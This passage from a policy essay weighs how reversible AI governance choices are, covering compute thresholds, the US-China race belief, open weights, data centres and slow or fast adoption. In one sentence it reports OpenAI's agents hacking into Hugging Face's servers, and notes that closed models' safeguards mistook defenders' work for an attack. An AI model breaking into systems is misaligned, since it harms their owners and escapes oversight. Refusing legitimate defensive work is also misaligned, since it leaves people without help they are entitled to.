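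Ord considered counting inference toward the threshold as well, but saw that the threshold would then depend on how each customer used a model, not just on the model itself. He suggested instead keeping a threshold at 10²⁶ and adding a lower one, perhaps 10²⁴, for models trained to benefit from large amounts of inference. He thought this might save the approach, though the rules would be more complicated and have fewer clear boundaries.

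Regulating inference directly would be harder still. Ansari assessed twenty ways of monitoring, verifying or restricting AI while people use it, and found that the basic technology for fifteen was already in commercial use. None would be adequate against a capable state running the model itself. Checking individual requests would also intrude on users' privacy much more than checking a handful of training runs.

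### How hard is the threshold to change?

Collingridge's two measures, time and cost, give different answers for different parts of the European rule.

The number is the easiest part to change. The Act requires the Commission to amend it when necessary to keep up with the state of the art, and lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons. The Commission does this by adopting a delegated act, and the European Parliament and the governments in the Council then have three months to object, which they can extend by another three. The Commission can use the same procedure to add benchmarks and other indicators of capability, so it could adopt something like Ord's second line, or a test of performance with generous inference, without a new law.

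Replacing the rule's basic structure would take much longer. The rule applies to "models", but Caputo observes that systems and agents built from several models may become the more important source of risk. Changing what the rule applies to would require the full legislative process, in which the Commission proposes the change and Parliament and the Council must agree to it.

So far the Commission has kept the threshold and changed only its interpretation. Its July 2025 guidelines explain which computation counts. They also set two other thresholds based on training compute. A model generally counts as general-purpose only if its training took more than 10²³ operations, and a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. If training compute becomes a worse guide to a model's abilities, the Commission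 will have three thresholds to reconsider.

The threshold has led regulators and companies to produce mostly paperwork and skills. The Commission's AI Office oversaw a code of practice that tells developers how to meet their duties, and the companies that follow it write safety frameworks, run evaluations and keep staff for both. Almost all of this would remain useful under a different trigger. A company that has learned to test its models for dangerous abilities could still use that skill if officials started selecting models by benchmark score, whereas a reprocessing plant or an ethanol distillery is much harder to reuse when the policy behind it changes.

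However, if the Commission raised the threshold, a company whose models fall between the old and new levels would save the cost of evaluations and would know exactly how much. People who might be harmed by a model below the threshold do not know who they are. The Commission is therefore more likely to raise the threshold than to lower it, much as EPA has used its power over biofuel volumes mainly in the direction that organised groups wanted.

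On his first day in office, President Trump revoked the executive order containing the American threshold of 10²⁶, 15 months after President Biden had signed it. This was one of the quickest reversals in this field, but it came with a change of government, and nobody had first shown that 10²⁶ was the wrong threshold. Within a year California and New York had put the same figure into statutes, which only their legislatures can amend. Their lawmakers may have independently judged it a good threshold, but it was also the obvious choice because it already appeared in companies' compliance plans. From 2027, California's technology department must recommend each year whether the legislature should update the definition.

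The threshold is not yet a case of lock-in, because lock-in requires a better alternative that officials know about and could feasibly adopt. The leading candidates are either supplements to the threshold or techniques that a determined user can evade. Europe designed the rule to be corrected, but nobody has corrected it yet. Part of the delay is reasonable, because critics disagree about whether to raise or lower the threshold. That reason would be less convincing if the Commission had a workable second indicator, such as a standard test with a fixed allowance of inference, and still relied on 10²⁵ alone.

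## The belief in an AI race with China

The belief that the United States is racing China to build the most powerful AI is much harder to check than whether a model crosses Europe's training threshold. A developer can calculate that, and the Commission can change the threshold. American governments have also based larger decisions on the belief in a race. It may still turn out to be true, unlike the beliefs that uranium was scarce and that there was a missile gap.

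The Biden and Trump administrations have both held this belief, though they disagreed on much else. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that President Biden's senior staff repeatedly brought up China in background interviews. President Trump's 2025 AI Action Plan opens by stating that the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance in AI". A January 2026 Pentagon memorandum mentions "the AI arms race" in a passage about system design, and *A Pentagon Memo Called It an "Arms Race." That Was the Point* (Singh, 2026) observes that the memorandum treats the race as a settled fact.

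But officials have meant different things by a race. Many Biden officials feared that China would be first to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. Several of Trump's advisers doubt that AGI is near. His former AI adviser David Sacks defined victory as a world that "runs on the American technology stack". Fear of a Chinese AGI is a reason to keep American chips out of China, while wanting the world to run on American technology is a reason to sell them there.

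The version that matters most for safety policy combines three claims, and any of them could be true without the others:

- China's leaders are trying to build AGI first.
- Whoever builds it first gains a lasting advantage.
- If American companies slowed down, China would take the lead.

### What China's leaders want

The US intelligence agencies' annual threat assessment, released on 18 March 2026, called AI a "defining technology for the 21st century" and China "the most capable competitor", according to Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026). The agencies judged that Beijing aims to displace the United States as the global AI leader by 2030, as The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* reports. The 2025 edition, quoted in Dawn's *China poses top military cyber threat to US*, described China's aim as becoming "the world's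 most influential AI power". A country could gain such influence by supplying cheap, adequate models to everyone else, so the agencies' judgement does not show that China is trying to reach AGI first. China itself published a similar goal in 2017, to become a world leader in AI by 2030.

Xi Jinping's statements can support either view. In October 2018 he told the Politburo that China should occupy the "commanding heights" of key AI technologies. In April 2025, at another Politburo session on AI, he stressed self-reliance and a focus on applications. That July he asked whether every province really needed to invest in AI and computing power.

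The Chinese government's AI plans are mostly about applications. Transformer reports that AI Plus, the main programme, which dates from August 2025, never mentions AGI or superintelligence. It aims for AI agents and smart devices to reach 70% adoption by 2027 and 90% by 2030, though it is unclear what counts as adoption. The five-year plan published in March 2026 says only that the country will "explore development paths" for general AI. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee on 16 April that Chinese policymakers want a general-purpose technology for factories, hospitals and public services, and that AGI is not their goal.

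Planned spending supports Chan's account. Alibaba, one of China's largest AI companies, planned to invest about $53 billion over three years, or $18 billion a year. Four American companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, an average of more than $160 billion each.

Some Chinese company heads do talk about AGI. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, also by Chan, names DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng and Alibaba CEO Eddie Wu as exceptions. Wu said in September 2025 that AGI was now a certainty and that the ultimate goal was self-improving superintelligence. The two men matter here because their companies make some of China's best models. Their ambitions are not government policy, but if Beijing decided to pursue AGI, it would already have companies that wanted to do so.

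China might also be hiding a sprint. Carlos Perez, a security specialist quoted by The Cipher Brief, points out that Chinese companies run models they have not released, so the real gap with the United States could be smaller or larger than it looks. But a sprint would need an enormous number of chips in a few places, and Transformer reports that the government has made no concerted move to centralise computing power.

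Beijing also lets companies give their best models away. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI produced Kimi K3, which may come close to the leading American models, and planned to release it openly like its predecessors. *Risk and reward*, a column in DT Next, took this as a sign that China sees AI as an ordinary technology to share and sell. A government that considered a model a decisive weapon would be unlikely to let anyone download it. The columnist had previously suspected that open release was a way for a trailing country to undercut American companies' profits. If so, the practice could end once China took the lead.

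On present evidence, China's leaders are probably not rushing to build AGI. This is a judgement about their intentions, which can change much faster than the size of a missile arsenal.

### What being first is worth

The case for a lasting advantage rests mainly on the idea that AI will do AI research. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, writes that AI has been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it increasingly helps build its own successors. If each model speeds up work on the next, a small lead could become a very large one.

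Suppose research doubles in speed once a company's models reach a certain level, and an American company gets there six months before a Chinese one. When the Chinese company reaches that level, the American one is ahead by 12 months' worth of progress at the old speed, twice its original lead. But the Chinese company then speeds up too, so it still reaches every later level six months after the American one. For the advantage to last, the leader would have to use those six months to do something the follower could not reverse, such as disabling the follower's computers.

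It is unclear what winning an AI race with China would mean. The Cipher Brief notes that armed forces take years to absorb new AI, which makes a lead of a few months "effectively meaningless" militarily. The Cipher Brief's *America's AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War*, an opinion piece, similarly argues that AI improves continuously and that no single threshold gives a decisive advantage. The United States had the only atomic bombs for four years without gaining lasting control over the Soviet Union. But these arguments are about AI that people have to put to use, and a system that could plan and carry out cyberattacks by itself might have an effect much sooner.

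Bauschard (*The Race to What?*, 2026) agrees with Amodei that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. He asks how a small lead in model quality would turn into military domination, and why anyone should assume that the American government would still control an AI powerful enough to outweigh factories, energy and alliances.

Some of the worry about China does not depend on who is first. A participant in Stanford FSI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security* argued that even if Chinese models stay six to nine months behind, they will eventually be capable enough to be dangerous in themselves. If that is right, widening the American lead would delay the danger but not remove it.

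### What slowing down would cost

Most estimates put China's best public models several months behind American ones. Epoch AI's average is about seven months, 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* gives six and a half, and DeepSeek put its own lag at three to six. An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief gives two to three months but no measurement. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds about two months to Epoch's figure, because American companies often hold back their strongest models for months before release.

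China has stayed this close with about a sixteenth of the leading American companies' computing power. To see how much of a lead that should give, take the earlier growth rates of fivefold a year for training computation and threefold for better methods. Effective computation then grows 15-fold a year, and

lead in years = ln(ratio of compute) ÷ ln(15)

For a ratio of 16 this is 1.02 years, or a little over 12 months. The Institute for Progress, a think tank that ChinaTalk cites, calculates about 13 months from past data. It estimates that Chinese companies make up about half of this by distilling American models. They also save money by buying training data that is months old, and copy methods that American companies have already shown to work.

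The formula also gives a rough cost for slowing down. The last column assumes that Chinese companies still gain 6.5 months by following.

| Share of their compute that US companies give up | Compute ratio left | Lead without following | Lead with following |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 12.3 months | 5.8 months |
| 10% | 14.4 | 11.8 months | 5.3 months |
| 50% | 8 | 9.2 months | 2.7 months |
| 75% | 4 | 6.1 months | none |

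A safety rule that reduced companies' compute by 1% would shorten America's lead over China by less than two days. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* similarly concluded in November 2025 that safety rules would have too little effect to matter. Giving up three quarters of the compute would eliminate the lead, so people who fear a drastic slowdown have a point.

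If American companies instead kept building at full speed but held each model back for six months of testing, Chinese companies would also have to wait six months for new models to learn from. ChinaTalk concludes that this would probably preserve the real gap and might widen it. The calculation assumes that the compute ratio stays at 16, which depends on chip policy, and that Chinese companies cannot replace what they now learn from American ones. Chan thinks Chinese companies' own research explains part of their progress, so they would probably slow down less than the calculation implies.

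The evidence therefore contradicts the claim that any slowdown would give China the lead. How much the United States could safely slow down depends on how much China relies on following American advances, which researchers can estimate only roughly.

### How companies promoted the race

Transformer's article draws on a forthcoming paper about how the technology industry has used the idea of a race with China. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018, after a privacy scandal at Facebook, Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate that restrictions on facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on the AI Action Plan and used it to support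 every proposal, including looser copyright rules for training data.

The companies, however, wanted different policies. Anthropic used the race to argue for tighter chip controls, while Nvidia argued that America would win by sharing its technology. Each position suits the company's business, since Anthropic competes with Chinese open models and Nvidia sells the chips. As with the Air Force and Army during the missile gap, both sides have an interest, so a sceptic cannot find the truth by discounting whoever has one. Transformer's main funder also funded some of the research centres that, by Transformer's account, shaped Biden's chip policy.

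The lobbying helps explain why the belief spread so widely, but it does not show that the belief is false. Repetition by many companies, think tanks and officials is therefore weak evidence for the belief. Several of the people involved moved between these groups, and many relied on the same few Chinese documents.

### The policies and what would remain

The 2025 AI Action Plan calls for fewer regulatory barriers, faster approval of data centres, more government purchases of AI and pressure on states not to regulate it. A president can replace the plan at any time. But if officials stopped believing in the race, they could still defend much of the plan as ordinary economic policy, and the data centres and contracts would remain.

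Chip export controls will be harder to undo. The first Trump administration cut the Chinese company Huawei off from its main chip manufacturer, and in October 2022 and October 2023 the Biden administration restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China as a whole. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces these controls partly to the fear that China might reach AGI first. The second Trump administration then eased some of them, partly because of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Challenges Jensen Huang's Vision of Global A.I. Integration* (2026).

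Dropping the belief in a race to AGI would not end China's effort to make its own chips, and there would still be a case for denying chips to the Chinese military. Nvidia had at least 90% of the Chinese AI chip market before 2023, but by 2025 Chinese suppliers had 41%. When Washington allowed sales of Nvidia's H200 chip again, Beijing limited imports to protect its own manufacturers. The United States could therefore lift its restrictions and still not regain its old market.

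China's chip ambitions go back decades and included an official plan in 2014 to lead the industry by 2030, but Chan judges that the controls intensified the effort. The controls slowed Chinese AI in the near term and may speed up Chinese chipmaking in the longer term. That tradeoff may still be worthwhile because Chinese production is small. An analysis that Anthropic cites puts Huawei's total output of computing power at 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment*.

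People have also used the race to argue against safety rules. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that SB 1047, a California bill to require safety tests for powerful models, would "let China take the lead on AI". The governor vetoed the bill, but his main stated objection was that it singled out the largest models regardless of how people used them. Sacks cited DeepSeek's R1 model as proof that Trump had been right to revoke Biden's executive order on AI, but DeepSeek released R1 on the day of the revocation, so it is very unlikely to have been the reason. Opponents of safety rules also object to their cost and to differences between states, and would do so even without the argument about China.

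### How large a lead is enough?

In September 2026 Amodei argued that AI companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. His essay proposes three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, companies in democracies would agree on common standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Altman publicly agreed that the industry needs to pace frontier development, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. Trump did not agree, and Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, quotes him as saying that "whoever wins AI wins".

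Amodei acknowledges a limit to his proposal, writing that if democracies slow down by more than their lead over China, projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party will pull ahead. He therefore wants to make the lead as large as possible through tighter chip controls and measures against distillation. He also thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels would greatly reduce the risk. But the measured lead is about half a year, so on his premise the United States cannot gain that time by slowing down on its own without falling behind.

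Zilan Qian, a researcher at the governance institute GovAI, replied to Amodei's essay that no lead ever seems large enough. People in Washington told Qian that stricter controls would put the United States further ahead and let it feel more comfortable about pacing. When Qian asked how far ahead was far enough, nobody had a clear answer.

Qian thinks people reason this way because they confuse the frontier of AI with other things China does well. Qian's essay examines six of these: talent, electricity, data, commercial success, open models and the spread of AI through the economy. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two thirds of it, and power cannot replace the advanced chips that China lacks. Chinese researchers abroad have not gone home in large numbers. Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in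 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025. Qian fears that "get ahead first" will become a permanent argument against regulating the speed of AI development.

Supporters of Amodei could answer by saying how large a lead they want. ChinaTalk estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow American companies at all, which would just cover the lower end of Amodei's year or two. A government could set a target of 12 months, choose a public measure such as Epoch's index, and commit to slowing down once the lead reached that size. The swine flu programme suffered because its leaders never said what evidence would change their plan, and advocates of a larger AI lead have not said what would change theirs. A target would also show whether the policy was feasible, since nobody knows how to stop all of the copying.

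By Amodei's earlier argument, a larger lead may matter less than he now implies. In a July 2026 letter, reported in *Anthropic propõe restrição à venda de chips à China* (2026), he wrote that China could not build more powerful models than the United States without American chips. If so, the United States could withhold its chips and slow down considerably without China overtaking it. He added that China can partly get around chip restrictions through distillation, but a company that trains on another's output usually stays behind it.

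### Acting on the belief

One side can start a race by preparing for it. If there is a 30% chance that China will sprint towards AGI whatever the United States does, and an American sprint would provoke one in half of the remaining cases, then an American sprint raises the chance of a Chinese one from 30% to 65%. Americans who saw China sprint would probably conclude that they had been right to expect it, but in 35 of every 65 such cases the American sprint would have caused the Chinese one.

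This has partly happened already in chips, where China's latest five-year plan calls for "extraordinary measures" to overcome the American-led controls. The evidence is thinner for AI models. China's commerce ministry called Amodei's essay further proof that the United States is pursuing "technological hegemony in AI" (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, heard a participant at a meeting in Shanghai say that the Action Plan's first line made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails. But angry statements do not amount to a national AGI programme, and Chinese companies were still releasing their models openly in the summer of 2026.

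Someone can believe in the race without wanting to speed it up. In *AI Is the Most Dangerous Arms Race in History*, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) believes the race is real and calls for the kind of doctrine and arms control that stabilised the Cold War. In *The U.S. and China Don't Need an AI Grand Bargain*, Singer (2026) thinks limited cooperation is possible without trust. He also warns that agreeing only on what both sides accept today could lock them into rules that become obsolete as the technology changes.

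Two essays published in October 2026 compare the AI race with the missile gap. *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap* (Vagle, 2026) argues that those who fear pacing misread China's capabilities. An essay in *Foreign Policy*, which the Azerbaijani news site Minval summarised in Russian, argues that Washington is measuring the wrong thing. In the 1950s the Air Force counted Soviet missiles that did not exist, and now officials watch model quality while China concentrates on getting AI into factories and selling it abroad. By mid-September, seven of the nine most popular models on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, were Chinese. On this view, the United States might build the best models and still lose the more important competition to get AI used in industry and sold abroad.

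That conclusion still assumes a race, but one for market share and industrial productivity. Several countries can do well in these gradual contests at once, and they give the United States no reason to rush the most powerful models. Qian similarly argues that adoption has little bearing on whether to slow down at the frontier.

The comparison with the Cold War fails in two ways. Americans in 1957 thought they were about to fall behind, whereas officials today know they are ahead and fear losing the lead. Belief in the missile gap also ended when satellites showed how few launchers the Soviet Union had, but satellites can't show what China's leaders will want in three years or what an unreleased model can do.

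An American slowdown in AI could slow China too, because Chinese AI depends partly on American models and chips. The Soviet missile program did not depend on American missiles in this way, and in 1961 the Pentagon had little reason to think that building fewer Minuteman missiles would make Soviet engineers work more slowly. Pacing AI development is therefore safer than the missile analogy suggests.

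Robert McNamara could also estimate how many missiles he needed from a list of targets, although he had other reasons for the final number. There is no such list for a lead in AI, which may be why nobody could give Qian a figure. A September 2026 essay in *Foreign Affairs*, as summarized by Minval Politika, points out that governments built nuclear weapons and can track much of the material, while private companies build AI faster than governments can regulate it. Kennedy's officials could settle on a thousand missiles in one budget, but an American president who wanted to slow AI down would need several competing companies to agree, or a law to compel them.

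## AI choices that are hard to undo

Some decisions about AI would be much harder to undo than the AI Action Plan, which a president who stopped believing in a race with China could rewrite within weeks.

| Choice | What makes it hard to reverse | The belief behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing a model's weights | Nobody can recall the copies | Open models help defenders more than attackers |
| Building data centres and power plants | Plant and debts that last for decades | Demand for computing will keep growing |
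| Federal law that overrides state law | Congress rarely passes laws, so it rarely repeals them | Differing state rules will hold AI back |
| A binding international halt | An inspectorate with reasons to keep its powers | Nobody will learn to control advanced AI in time |
| Legal personhood for AI systems | Property, contracts and other people's claims | AI systems have interests, or the law needs someone to hold responsible |
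| Handing state functions to AI | The people who could do the work have left | AI does the work as well, and people could take over again |

Experts broadly agree about computing demand but disagree sharply about a halt and personhood. On those two questions, the risk is that one side gets its way while it happens to be in power.

### Published weights

Anyone who has a model's weights, the numbers set during its training, can run the model without its developer. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Anthropic, which keeps its weights private, was able to find and ban customers who had used its model Claude in ways that might support biological weapons. If Anthropic had published the weights, those people could have run Claude on their own machines and removed its safety training. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and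 Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, thinks export controls can still help at the right points in the supply chain, but agrees that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights.

In July 2026 more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter asking policymakers not to prohibit open weights. The signatories accepted that the risks were real but argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' models. At least one incident supports this argument. When OpenAI's agents hacked into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, Hugging Face's staff investigated with open models because the safeguards on closed ones mistook their work for an attack. Anthropic did not sign the letter but came out against blanket bans within days, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight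 AI models* (2026). Many of the signatories sell chips or computing to people who run open models, so the number of signatures is weak evidence for their position.

In *AI #179 Part 2*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argues that no law can both let anyone publish any model and deal with catastrophic risks.

A developer that withholds a model can still publish it later, so option value favours waiting. The benefit of waiting depends on what other developers do. If another company will publish an equally capable model in four months, withholding delays access to that capability by only four months. For this reason, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) recommends assessing marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what is already available. This test is sensible for a single release but can miss the risk that builds up over a series. Suppose each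 of ten releases adds one percentage point to the chance that an amateur could make a dangerous pathogen. Each would look harmless compared with the one before it, but together they would add ten points, an increase no regulator would have approved at once.

### Data centres and their power

A data centre's chips go out of date within a few years, while a power station built to supply the centre may run for forty. If demand for computing stopped growing, companies could stop buying chips within one budget cycle, but someone would still owe money on the power station.

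Suppose a utility builds a $3 billion gas plant for a data centre and plans to recover the cost evenly over 30 years, but the data centre has signed only a 15-year contract. If the data centre leaves when the contract ends, $1.5 billion will still be unrecovered, and households and other businesses will probably pay it. Under a 30-year contract, the technology company would pay that amount itself, even if it had overestimated how long it would need the plant.

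The US Atomic Energy Commission's 1974 forecast of nuclear capacity was about 20 times too high, so forecasts of a boom in electricity demand deserve some suspicion. But recent forecasts of AI revenue have mostly been too low, and a power station, unlike a reprocessing plant, can sell to other customers if AI demand falls short. High demand for electricity may already be keeping old coal plants open, and the emissions may be the more lasting effect.

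### Overriding state law

In 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state laws regulating AI, as part of a budget bill. The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. Winter and Bullock (2026) explain in *Radical Optionality* why such a ban would have been hard to undo. Congress enacted only 27 laws in 2023, so it would have been unlikely to repeal the ban or replace the state laws with federal ones. They call the feared patchwork of state rules "almost purely hypothetical", since the United States has hardly any laws yet that regulate the development of advanced AI.

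The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, paired federal transparency rules with a permanent override of state laws. Mowshowitz notes that only one Commerce Department official could have enforced the federal rules, so the states could not have stepped in if that person did nothing. The bill's sponsor has since revised it. In December, Transformer reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* that three major proposals for regulating advanced AI were pending in Congress and that none would override stronger state laws.

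### An international halt

Legally, a treaty that stopped the training of more powerful AI models would be easy to leave. States could end it by agreement or withdraw, as North Korea said it was doing from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003. The inspection system would be harder to dismantle. Inspectors can track uranium without monitoring the people who use nuclear electricity, but AI chips have countless ordinary uses, so checking how they are used means monitoring their users. An authority with that control over a basic economic resource could use it to stay in power.

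Halting AI development because of a mistaken belief about its dangers would deprive the world of AI's benefits until governments agreed to lift the halt. If the belief is right and there is no halt, the mistake may be impossible to correct. A mistaken halt therefore looks easier to reverse, but only if the people enforcing it would give up their powers. Winter and Bullock oppose a halt and think it has no realistic chance in the near future.

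### Personhood and state functions

Legal personhood would let an AI system own property, sign contracts and sue. A government that withdrew the status would have to decide who got the property and who honoured the contracts, and everyone with a claim would have a reason to resist. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider a status of "electronic persons" for the most advanced robots. The Commission never proposed one, and Idaho and Utah have since passed laws against AI personhood. Refusing personhood may also do permanent harm if some AI systems can suffer. A government that is unsure could begin with limited protection against mistreatment, without property rights, because adding those rights later would be easier than withdrawing them.

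Replacing officials with AI can be hard to undo, because a government that switches the system off may no longer have the staff to do the work. Suppose a benefits office replaces all 1,000 of the staff who decide its 500,000 claims a year, and finds five years later that the system makes serious errors. If it switches the system off and needs two years to recruit and train new staff, a million claims will pile up. Keeping 100 people to decide a random tenth of the claims would have given it experienced staff to train the others, and 50,000 human decisions a year to compare with the system's. This would cost a tenth of the old wage bill, and an office under pressure to save money would probably cut those jobs.

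### An order that lasted 18 days

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter about its two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the company now needed a licence to give any foreign person access, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The department withdrew the order on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026), and access returned the next day.

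Officials had feared that hostile users could get around the models' safeguards. The decision did not go through the usual checks, and Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed it and did not have to (S&P Global, 2026). The department could still reverse the decision quickly, because one official had signed it and it named only Anthropic, which ran the models itself. If Anthropic had already published the models' weights, the decision would have had almost no effect.

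The practice that grew up around the order has outlasted it. Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to let federal authorities test its advanced models before release. Semafor's *White House limits OpenAI model release* reports that the White House asked OpenAI to offer its next model only to users the government had approved. The conservative Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) and the liberal Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* both conclude that companies now need permission in practice.

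The administration reportedly finished a "voluntary framework" for such reviews in early August and did not publish it. In November it was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information. A future president could stop making these requests. But nobody outside the administration can challenge or amend rules they have not seen, and unpublished rules are unlikely to have an expiry date that anyone will enforce.

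### When slow adoption pays

Two economic models of how fast a society should adopt a technology that might prove harmful reach opposite conclusions, mainly because they make different assumptions about how people will discover the harm.

In the model of Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, each sector of the economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. There is some chance that the new one will turn out to be disastrous, and a sector that has switched by then may be unable to switch back. A planner should therefore let a sector switch only when

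gain this year > chance of disaster this year × chance of being stuck × loss if stuck

They give an example with a 20% chance that a disaster will ever come, an average wait of 20 years if it does, and a 50% chance that any given sector will be stuck. Damage in a sector is one to five times its output. The old technology improves by 2% a year, and people discount the future at 4%. Applying their rule to these figures gives the share of sectors that should have switched:

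| Year | New technology improves 2.6% a year | New technology improves 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 100% | 58% |

Adoption is slow because waiting provides information about the risk of disaster. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance that one will ever happen has fallen from 20% to about 8%. Surprisingly, society should eventually adopt a faster-improving technology more slowly, because a disaster would do more damage as the technology becomes more powerful, and a few years' delay sacrifices little when its future benefits grow almost as fast as people discount them.

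This effect depends heavily on the gap between the discount rate and the rate of improvement. A permanent yearly loss counts for about 71 times its initial size when the technology improves by 2.6% a year, and 500 times when it improves by 3.8%. The model stops working once improvement reaches the discount rate of 4%, so it cannot describe the very rapid growth that some people expect from AI. It also assumes that a year without incident is equally strong evidence of safety whether every sector uses the technology or none does.

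Companies would adopt AI faster than a social planner would, because they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing its use according to each sector's risk, or temporarily barring it in the riskiest sectors while allowing it in the others.

### When fast adoption pays

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, uses a two-period model in which harm comes to light only if people use the technology. If AI is harmful and a planner allows 40% of possible uses in the first period, the chance of discovering the harm is 40%.

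Suppose full use brings a benefit of 1 in each period, harm would cause a loss of 4, and the planner values the second period at 0.9 of the first. Without learning, the planner should allow AI only if the chance of harm is below 25%. If the chance is 27% and adoption is reversible, full use has an expected loss of 0.08 in the first period. But it also reveals whether AI is harmful, and the 73% chance of continuing safely in the second period is worth 0.66, so the planner should allow full use. The table gives the best level of use in the first period.

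| Chance that AI is harmful | No learning | Learning from use, reversible | Learning from use, irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | All | All | All |
| 20% | All | All | 69% |
| 27% | None | All | 45% |
| 35% | None | All | None |
| 45% | None | None | None |

When adoption cannot be reversed, learning makes an optimist more cautious and can make a mild pessimist bolder. Gans also considers harms that researchers can find in a laboratory. Such research gives no reason to change the pace of use if adoption is reversible, but if it is irreversible, the planner should wait for the results, as Acemoglu and Lensman found.

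His argument is strongest for effects that depend on how people behave, such as how AI changes schoolwork or how a new algorithm changes social media. It is much weaker if the first sign of harm is itself a catastrophe, because in the model a planner who sees harm can stop without further loss.

Neither model implies that all AI should be adopted or released at the same speed. An office that tries an AI assistant can stop using it, and will learn things from using it that laboratory tests could not have shown, so Gans's argument applies. Publishing the weights of a model that might help someone make a pathogen is irreversible, and testers can check for that ability before release, so there is a good case for waiting.

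Gans would also fund AI designs that the market neglects, so that a regulator who finds a serious fault in one design has an alternative. The Atomic Energy Commission did the opposite when it underfunded the alternatives to the sodium-cooled breeder reactor.

### Radical optionality

Winter and Bullock work at the Institute for Law & AI. Their strategy, which they call radical optionality, is for governments to avoid heavy regulation for now while quickly building the capacity to regulate well later. It rests on four assumptions:

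1. There is a real possibility that within ten years AI will transform society at least as much as the industrial revolution did.
2. Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, how dangerous they will be, or how best to govern them.
3. A technology with such military importance will eventually need some government oversight.
4. Building the institutions for that oversight takes years, so governments cannot wait until the technology arrives.

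They would first have developers publish their safety policies and report more sensitive details privately to a federal agency, with auditors later checking both. They estimate that President Biden's proposed reporting rule would have required about five companies to send one email every few months. They would also legally protect employees who report serious dangers, even if nobody has broken a law. California's law protects only staff responsible for managing catastrophic risks.

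The rest of the programme mostly concerns skills and security. Governments would test models themselves, share results with allies, set security standards to stop foreign spies from stealing model weights, and pay enough to hire experts. Private specialists could form an emergency reserve. Britain gives its AI Security Institute roughly ten times the funding of its American counterpart, and the two authors think even that is far too little.

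Lawmakers who want to be able to correct mistakes would also write rules that officials can update. SB 1047, the California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Four months after the veto, DeepSeek released a leading model whose final training run had apparently cost less than $6 million. If the bill had passed, changing the $100 million threshold would have required a new law.

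Their strategy postpones licensing, bans and other direct limits on what companies may build. They also leave out broader emergency powers, because a government could abuse them. They accept that most of the new capacity will be redundant if AI progress stalls.

The European Union already imposes reporting duties. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has also been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the EU market, and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The United States has no equivalent federal statute.

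The weakest argument in Winter and Bullock's essay is that, with stakes this high, a 5% chance of some benefit would justify nearly any public spending. The same reasoning would have supported every breeder reactor, since advocates of those reactors also thought civilisation's future energy supply was at stake. An institute with an almost unlimited budget will also have staff and contractors who need the threat to continue. The essay's individual proposals are cheap and don't need this argument.

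They want laboratories to guard model weights against theft, because a government loses its options once a rival has them. But they propose no limit on developers who choose to publish their weights, which would also give the rival access.

### The case for waiting

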